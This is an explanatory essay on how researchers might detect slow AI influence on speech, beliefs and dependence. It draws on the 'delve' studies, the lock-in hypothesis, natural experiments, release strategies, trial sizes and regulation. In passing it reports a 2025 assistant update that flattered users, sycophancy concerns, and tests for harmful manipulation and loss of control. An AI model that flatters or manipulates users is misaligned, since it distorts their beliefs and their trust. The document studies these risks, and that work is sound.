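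These changes are far too small for a listener to notice. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. At an ordinary speaking pace, that is one or two more uses in over 100 hours of talk.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's word choice without their noticing, but it does not show that the change lasts more than a few minutes.

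Podcast guests may also have changed after 2022. More of them probably came to talk about AI, and these guests might already have spoken a little like ChatGPT. This can't explain the experiment's results, and it is a weaker explanation for the changes in education and business podcasts. Overall, there is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people speak.

People's increased use of words like "delve" is not evidence that ChatGPT changed what they think. A presenter who says "delve into the budget" instead of "look at the budget" can have the same opinion of the budget as before. But the change in wording does show that something can pass from a chatbot into everyday speech without people noticing. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a word favoured by one very well-connected speaker also reached people who had never talked to that speaker. If opinions spread in the same way, people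 who don't use chatbots would be exposed to them too.

Public discussion may have helped reverse the rise of "delve". Its use began to fall around mid-2024, when it was becoming notorious as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI was making GPT-4o free. OpenAI's later models also used the word less, so people may have been avoiding it or seeing it less often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common, perhaps because fewer people joked about them.

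Researchers had unusually favourable conditions for finding this effect, so it is less of a success for wide deployment than it looks. They could count an odd word in years of old recordings, almost nothing except AI would have made the word popular, and one company's models dominated for about 18 months. A shift in opinions about trade unions would be harder to trace to AI, because those opinions have many other causes and people now use many different models.

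### The lock-in hypothesis

If people can pick up words from models, they may pick up opinions too. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes that a feedback loop between models and their users could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. In this loop, a model learns a common opinion from people and repeats it to its users, who take it as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next model then learns from what those users write.

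In the paper's mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number, such as the share of benefit claims that are fraudulent. In each round, every participant gets a new piece of evidence that is accurate on average but contains random error. The AI also combines everyone's current estimates and tells the people the result.

The weight λ₁ measures how much the AI trusts each person's estimate, and λ₂ measures how much each person trusts the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking an estimate to be as precise as claimed, and a weight of 0.1 means taking it to be a tenth as precise. People mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source when part of its answer came from them.

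Suppose one person learns something. It reaches the AI with weight λ₁, and then reaches each of the N − 1 people with weight λ₂. Each trip through the AI therefore multiplies the total weight that the group gives this evidence by:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this product is 0.9, each echo is weaker than the last, and new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, each echo is stronger, and after 50 trips the echo of an early piece of evidence has about 117 times its original weight. The random errors in the first few rounds then overwhelm everything people learn later. The paper proves that the group is certain to settle on the truth eventually if the product is at or below 1, and has no chance of doing so if it is above 1. The add-and-fade formula with feedback has the same kind of threshold, but here the feedback passes through the whole population.

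The threshold is easy to cross in the model. With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1, and with a million people, slightly above 0.001. But this result depends on the assumption that the AI becomes more confident with every user it learns from. If the AI averaged people's views instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to treat the AI as more reliable than it claims to be, however many users it had. Real training may fall somewhere between these two cases. The people in the model also never talk to each other. The researchers acknowledge that fact-checking and an AI's independent sources of knowledge could work against lock-in.

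They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with a view taken from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the group ended up near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. However, the copies received no new evidence and had instructions about how far to trust the authority, which real people would probably follow less closely.

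The test on real conversations used WildChat, which contains about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 people who used ChatGPT through another website over a year. The researchers extracted more than five million concepts, arranged them in a hierarchy, and measured how closely related two randomly chosen concepts were, on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

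On these subjects, the concepts in people's messages became less diverse over time among GPT-4 users but more diverse among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers then looked for a sudden bend in the trend whenever the website switched to a new version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Other measures mostly agreed, though one showed the opposite at one switch. When the researchers followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

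A new version might have changed what people used the website for. If the new version wrote better essays, for example, more students might have come with the same few essay questions. The loop also requires that new versions learned from people whom older versions had influenced, which the study assumes but doesn't test.

Even if the loss of diversity is real, it may not mean that people are coming to agree. If every user started asking about immigration, their messages would become more alike, even if half wanted open borders and half wanted closed ones. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell. For now, lock-in is a coherent theory supported by suggestive evidence about what people type, but there is no direct evidence that a population has come to share a false belief.

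### What Fox News can teach researchers

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that exposes some people to something more than others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. It can deal with self-selection without a randomised trial. An example from television shows how much researchers can learn about slow influence this way.

Viewers of Fox News, a right-leaning American cable channel, are much more likely than CNN's to be Republicans. The political scientist Gregory Martin told a Niskanen Center podcast that much of this difference comes from conservatives choosing a conservative channel. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used channel numbers to separate this choice from the channel's effect on its viewers. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and Fox's number varied from place to place, largely because local cable companies had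 added new channels in whatever order they negotiated contracts and upgraded equipment.

A one-standard-deviation difference in Fox's channel position changed viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week. Among people who watched more for this reason, the extra viewing raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points.

Cable companies might have given Fox a low channel number where they expected conservative customers. But Fox's cable channel number didn't predict how counties had voted in 1996, before the channel could have had much influence. It also didn't predict how much local satellite customers watched Fox. Satellite customers had the same channel list nationwide, so if cable companies had given Fox lower numbers in conservative areas, satellite customers there should have watched more Fox too.

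Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model of viewing and voting to estimate that, without Fox, the Republicans would have lost 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The later figures are less certain than the 0.3 points because they depend on more assumptions. In the model, the effect grew because more people watched Fox and the channel moved further to the right. Viewers who became more conservative also wanted more conservative news, as in the feedback models of AI influence. A researcher who stopped in 2000, four years after Fox launched, would have missed most of this influence, and ChatGPT has been available for only four years.

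The petition website Change.org created a similar natural experiment when it offered an AI tool for drafting petitions to everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before offering it in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, measured how petitions changed in the first three countries and subtracted the change in Australia, where petitions had followed similar trends beforehand.

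The tool lengthened the typical petition by about 54 words, from 110, and made petitions 23% more similar to each other. Independent readers found the petitions written with access to AI more persuasive, but those petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures.

This is good evidence that people's wording changed, since the tool probably wrote more than half of the petitions in countries that had it. It doesn't show whether their beliefs changed. A man who wants a zebra crossing outside his daughter's school still wants one after an AI has rewritten his request to "implement" it. The result is also a small reason not to assume that text people rate as persuasive will change what they do.

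### Outages and a national ban

Chatbots sometimes fail without warning, leaving all their users briefly without them. In *Generative AI and the stock market*, Chong describes a study of eight ChatGPT outages in 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. American share trading fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The drop began about half an hour into an outage and was larger for companies with news that day, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to understand the news. The study measured reliance on a tool, which isn't necessarily harmful.

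*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) comes closer to measuring belief. It compares 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. During outages, small investors traded about 6% less, signs of disagreement about individual shares increased, and different companies' share prices moved together less. The paper concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer", which makes investors' beliefs more alike.

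But the study infers these beliefs from prices and trading volumes. It has no records of individual accounts or of what investors asked ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, investors might have reacted to the same news at different speeds, which would make prices move together less even if nobody's opinion had changed. Some investors probably switched to another chatbot, in which case the study underestimates the effect of AI as a whole.

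Even a perfect outage study would miss belief drift, because outages are too short. If half of an accumulated shift fades in a month, only about 0.2% fades during a two-hour outage.

Changes to AI companions can last much longer. Do and colleagues collected 30 cases in which a company closed or altered a companion, and analysed more than seven million Reddit posts and comments from before and after 19 of those cases. They used discussions of films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant to account for wider trends. Immediately after the changes, users' posts showed more anxiety, stress, suicidal language and emotionally intense grief. Most of these increases were larger when the change took away something that had supported the relationship.

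Some of the suicidal language may have come from people discussing the news. Character.AI, for example, restricted teenagers' access after legal pressure over a 14-year-old's suicide. The researchers included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, except for complete closures and loss of access, so the average is weak evidence about changes that nobody minded. Like the protests over GPT-4o, the study shows that losing a companion can upset people, but not whether they were worse off for having had it. It also covers only the first two weeks after each change.

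The best natural experiment involving a whole country took place in Italy, where the government banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the ban was unexpected and affected one country, where people already used ChatGPT widely. Comparing Italy with its neighbours would also avoid much of the spillover problem, because an Italian's friends and colleagues lost access too.

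Researchers used this opportunity mainly to study work and money. Bertomeu and colleagues studied the value of Italian companies' shares. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), an account of the same research, says the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors widened during the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a large but brief fall in programmers' output. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian programmers with those in France and Portugal, and measured whether they acquired new skills. The skills measure is relevant to one kind of dependence, but none of these studies measured people's political opinions, values or whom they confided in.

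Many Italians also got around the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that the share of Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 20.6 percentage points higher in Italy in the working week after the ban. Martin and Yurukoglu found a similar problem in an earlier study of Fox News, where nearly 40% of the places supposedly without the channel had it. A comparison that ignores such hidden exposure will tend to underestimate the effect.

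A survey of Italians' beliefs might have found little anyway. At the rate used above, about half of any accumulated shift would have faded in four weeks, but ChatGPT had existed for only four months, so most people had accumulated little. The same ban today would be more informative about drift, although people could easily switch to another assistant.

AI research lacks an equivalent of the Fox channel number, a small accident that changes people's exposure for years. The assistant preinstalled on a phone might provide one, if a manufacturer used different assistants in otherwise similar regions. Researchers would need to know how opinions were changing in each region before the phones arrived, and to check that buyers hadn't chosen their phone for its assistant.

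## What wide, staged and restricted release could each detect

A developer decides who gets a new model and when, so researchers don't have to rely on an accident like Fox's channel number. If the developer made even some of those decisions at random, it would create the comparison group that population data lack. Developers usually decide based on safety, cost and competition, which makes the groups much harder to compare.

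Staged and open-weight releases are also common. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to one group after another until everyone has it. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a copy.

| Release | Who uses the model | Who doesn't | Who can see the conversations | How long a comparison could last |
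|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Anyone who wants to | People who choose not to | The developer | Years, but only if the developer keeps a holdout group |
| Staged | Early groups, then everyone | Later groups, for a while | The developer | Until the last group gets access |
| Restricted | Selected organisations or people | Almost everyone | The developer and the selected organisations | As long as the restriction |
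| Open weights | Anyone who can run a copy or find a service that does | People who choose not to | Whoever runs each copy | Years, but nobody can enforce a holdout group |

Open weights make it easier to study a model but harder to study its users. The exact version stays available, so an auditor could still test it years later, which may be impossible with the models the newsreader used. Researchers can also alter the model, as Kirk and colleagues did to make its friendliness adjustable. But nobody has records of all the conversations, and a developer who discovers a slant can't recall the copies.

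### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, not slow influence, but the case shows what a restricted release can and can't reveal. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, describes the model as able to outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company added about 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

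Restricted access worked well here because the partners knew what they were looking for and could check what they found. If a program crashes whenever someone sends it a certain message, the flaw is real, but no similar check exists for an opinion that has drifted.

The partners were also using the model only for computer security, so they had no reason to ask it about the news or a quarrel at home. The restricted period could therefore reveal very little about drift or dependence. Anthropic's system card, which reports its tests of Mythos Preview, calls evaluations of user wellbeing and political bias "less relevant" because so few people would use the model, and puts them in an appendix. This is a sensible priority when the users are engineers scanning code.

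Outside testers examined the model for harmful manipulation, but tests before a release can't follow people for a year. Anthropic also planned to rely on its public models in its bug bounty programme for finding holes in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, presumably because more people would find more holes.

Ordinary conversations became important again when Anthropic prepared a related model, Fable 5, for public release. Its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that some responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that new instructions for the Claude.ai website largely dealt with the problem. Testers could find this before release because a bad reply is visible in a single conversation. The new instructions wouldn't necessarily protect someone using the model through another company's app.

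### Scrutiny or a comparison group?

Restricted release helps against slow influence because it limits how many people a slanted model can affect before anyone understands it, and because it leaves a large population that hasn't used the model. Even if Mythos Preview had a political slant, it could have directly influenced only the staff of about 200 organisations.

The people left out of a restricted release are a poor comparison group. Since October 2026, for example, Anthropic has offered its advanced hacking capabilities in three tiers to security professionals who qualify. This is a reasonable way to prevent misuse, but security engineers differ from the public in age, income and politics, and they use the model for different things. Most people without access can also use other assistants, which may have the same slant.

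Wide release lets ordinary users and independent critics find problems. The public exposed the flattery of April 2025 within a weekend, and Tadepalli's argument that AI persuasion isn't visible in real elections depends on campaigns having had access to persuasive models. But once nearly everyone uses an assistant, researchers face the same problem as Rose's doctors in the country where everyone smokes, because they have few non-users left for comparison.

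How a developer chooses the users therefore matters more than how many there are. A developer could, for example, invite volunteers to try a new assistant, give it to a randomly chosen half, and ask the rest to wait a year. This restricted release would still have ordinary users, and it would allow a fair comparison. If enough people took part, it could reveal more about belief drift than a public launch to a hundred million people.

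### How many people are enough?

As a rule of thumb, each of the two groups in a simple trial needs about 16/d² people, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. With n people in each group, chance makes the difference between the group averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations. An effect has to be about 2.8 times that size for the trial to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting it. Setting d equal to 2.8√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7/d², which researchers round up to 16/d².

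Detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people, as Kalla's two results illustrate. Detecting an effect of 0.36, like that of the single open conversation, takes about 120 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.034, like that of eight weeks of covert argument, takes about 13,800, roughly thirteen times as many as each group probably had.

A study needs fewer people if researchers ask about opinions beforehand and adjust for how people differed at the start. With a correlation of 0.8 between the earlier and later answers, this cuts the requirement by 64%, from 13,800 people per group to about 5,000. A developer with a vast number of users could also survey many more people who have the model than people who don't. The smaller group then needs only about 8/d² people, or 6,900 for an effect of 0.034 without adjusting for earlier opinions.

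The rule covers shifts in an average, so researchers who suspect sycophancy would have to analyse left-wing and right-wing users separately. Rare harms need a different calculation. To detect a rise in psychotic episodes from one to three per 10,000 people a year, a trial would need to follow roughly 80,000 people per group for a year. Wide release has an advantage here because only a widely used product has that many users, but the developer would still need a comparison group without the product.

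### Holdout groups and random rollouts

A holdout group is a set of people from whom the developer deliberately withholds a product or feature. A developer would struggle to keep people from using any assistant for a year, since they could open a rival's. But it could easily withhold one feature, such as memory, or leave a random 1% of users on the previous version.

A staged release that kept some users on the old version would help with attribution, because a difference between the groups would point to a particular feature or version. It wouldn't detect a slant that both versions share, since both groups would shift in the same direction. The developer would also have to run the old model for longer, and it couldn't ethically withhold an update that made the assistant safer for suicidal users.

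Companies already randomly assign users to groups in A/B tests. To detect slow influence, they would have to keep the groups apart for months. Besides measuring whether users like the new version, they would have to measure what users think about a range of public issues, whom they turn to after a bad day, and how well they can write a letter without help.

A staged release can produce similar evidence if the order is random. Suppose a developer divides users into four groups by lottery and gives a new assistant to another group every three months. The first group will have used it for nine months before the last group gets it, and until then the last group shows what would have happened without it. Everyone gets the assistant in the end, which makes the delay easier to defend than permanently withholding it from some users.

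The length of the delay matters a great deal. The table assumes that an assistant shifts opinion by 0.01 standard deviations each month and compares two assumptions about fading.

| Delay between first and last group | People needed per group if nothing fades | People needed per group if 42% of the shift survives each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 3 months | 18,000 | 63,000 |
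| 9 months | 2,000 | 54,000 |
| 1 year | 1,100 | 54,000 |

If the influence accumulates, lengthening the delay helps detection far more than recruiting more people. The effect is twelve times as large after a year as after a month, so the trial needs less than a hundredth of the people. If the influence fades, waiting longer than three months hardly helps, but the shift also levels off at less than 0.02 standard deviations, which is much less worrying. A long trial that finds nothing in groups of 2,000 would therefore be quite reassuring about steady accumulation, though it couldn't rule out a small effect that had levelled off.

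Staged releases seldom last this long. OpenAI rolled out its April 2025 update over two days, which is long enough to notice a crash or a sudden increase in complaints. The order in which users get a model usually isn't random either. If paying customers get it first, researchers are comparing people who pay for AI with people who don't.

Spillover between the early and late groups could still distort the result. A developer could reduce it by randomising whole regions instead of individuals, but people in the same region tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in each region, and differences between regions account for just 1% of the variation in opinion. To detect an effect of 0.034, they would need about eleven times as many people as if they had randomised individuals. That is around 150 regions in each group, so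 only a company with customers in hundreds of regions could run the trial.

### Lessons from Facebook, Instagram and X

Social media researchers have already run experiments of this kind on working products. In the largest, Meta worked with outside academics during the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced participants' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with ones that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

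People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that reduced how much 23,377 users saw from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. Such posts fell from about 54% of what people saw to 36%. People partly made up for this by reacting to a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

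An effect of 0.12 in three months would be large for slow influence, about three and a half times the effect Kalla found in two months. Hostility between American parties grew by roughly 1.1 standard deviations over four decades, an average of about 0.007 every three months. Even if social media had caused all of that growth, a simple three-month trial would need more than 300,000 people per group to detect it. These experiments are therefore good evidence against rapid effects but can't rule out slow ones.

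They also changed one person's feed at a time while everyone else's stayed the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that this misses the algorithm's effect on what people write, for example when users change the kind of posts they write because the algorithm rewards it.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests another reason why the Meta experiments found so little. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to keep to one feed for about seven weeks. They assigned the feeds at random, so some people had to switch and others kept the feed they already used. The table shows the effect of switching compared with staying. Positive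 numbers are shifts in a conservative direction.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index of views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

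All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant effects from switching off, because those groups had about 1,900 people each, compared with about 600 in each switching-on group. If switching the algorithm off had undone its effect, the index should have moved back by about 0.12 standard deviations. The published figures make a reversal of more than about 0.03 unlikely.

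Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned off the algorithm would still see posts from the accounts they had followed.

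The experiment doesn't show that anyone kept their new opinions after going back, since nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it on had originally chosen the chronological feed, unlike the three-quarters of participants who used the algorithm by default, and they may have been easier to influence in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect of switching it on is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat a lack of change after switching something off as proof that it never had an effect.

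An AI assistant's effects could also last after someone stops using it. That person might still get the newsletters it recommended, or have fewer friends to ring. But if most adults already use an assistant, researchers can no longer study what happens when those adults first start. Researchers can still randomise when people get a new feature or model, and would learn more by doing so at launch than by withdrawing it years later.

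The choice of questions mattered too. Switching on X's algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other side, so researchers who asked only about those would have found nothing.

### Panels and planned breaks

The researchers in the Meta and X experiments had different access to data. X didn't cooperate, so Gauthier and colleagues mostly had to ask participants whether they had kept to their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had. They also couldn't know whether X changed its algorithm during the study. But they didn't need X's permission, because X let all users switch feeds. Outsiders could do the same with AI by paying random users to turn off an assistant's memory or keep to one model, where the product allows it.

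With Meta's cooperation, Nyhan and colleagues could link each volunteer's Facebook records to five surveys, two before the change and three while it was in force. They could also see in the records that a technical fault had let more like-minded posts through on 2 and 3 November, as Americans were voting. Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and couldn't block publication of any results.

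An AI company could set up a similar panel of users who agree to share their chats and answer the same survey every few months. Researchers could then follow the newsreader for a year and see what the assistant said about unions, which version said it, and when the newsreader's opinion began to change. They could also detect dependence that never appears in a chat by asking people how often they see their friends.

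Joining a panel would mean sharing a year of private conversations, which many people would find more intrusive than sharing a Facebook feed, and those who have confided most in an assistant might be the least willing. A panel would be most useful combined with a holdout group or a random rollout, which would deal with self-selection. The chats could then help explain any difference between the groups.

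Researchers can also pay randomly chosen users to stop using a platform for a while. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes two earlier experiments that did this with Facebook, while other participants kept using it as usual. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and that leaving it during the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the effect on Trump support did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave a platform also stop seeing the accounts they would still see if they only turned off its algorithm, which may be why leaving had more effect.

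A break from the assistant would have to be long to reveal a shift. Suppose a year of use has moved people by 0.1 standard deviations, and half of the remaining shift fades each month after they stop. After two weeks, they would have moved back by only about 0.03, and a simple trial would need around 19,000 people per group to detect the change. After three months, they would have moved back by almost 0.09, and about 2,100 people per group would be enough. If part of the shift is permanent, a break of any length would miss that part.

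Breaks are better suited to detecting dependence, since researchers could see within days whether people struggle to write or decide things alone. They would have to allow for the distress of the break itself, because in Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness about the conversations ending rose most in the final week. Distress that passes in a few days, after which the person starts calling family again, is very different from distress that lasts a month.

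Unplanned breaks in access are a poor substitute for a planned comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that people lost access to Fable 5 for about two weeks in June 2026, when the American government imposed export controls on it over security concerns. The suspension was worldwide, so no group still had the model to serve as a comparison, and users could turn to other assistants in the meantime.

### What the law requires

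European and Californian rules address manipulation and companion chatbots, but none of the rules described here requires a developer to follow users over time and compare them with people who didn't use the product.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted its non-binding guidelines two days later, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The ban covers distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" (quoted by Inside Privacy), so it isn't limited to dramatic individual cases. The preamble's explanation of the related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities also mentions harms that accumulate over time, and the guidelines treat cumulative effects as relevant to whether a harm is significant.

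In principle, then, many small pushes could break the law, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold as high, with some highly subjective elements. A regulator would need evidence that the pushes had added up to significant harm, and the ban doesn't require a company to collect it. A company might hesitate to run a year-long trial that could produce proof against it, although careful testing could also help it show that it had taken suitable precautions.

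The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring measurement. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign that chapter agree to assess four kinds of large-scale risk: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's outside testers examined Mythos Preview for the same four risks.

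The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. This description fits a propaganda campaign better than a slant that nobody intended. Signatories also have to keep monitoring a model after release, but they can largely choose how. They could use a panel or a holdout group, or they could rely on user feedback and incident reports, the methods least likely to reveal slow influence.

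California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. As passed, it requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires them to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports will create a public record of one severe and visible problem. They won't show whether users have become more dependent, since someone can rely on a chatbot for every decision without needing a crisis line.
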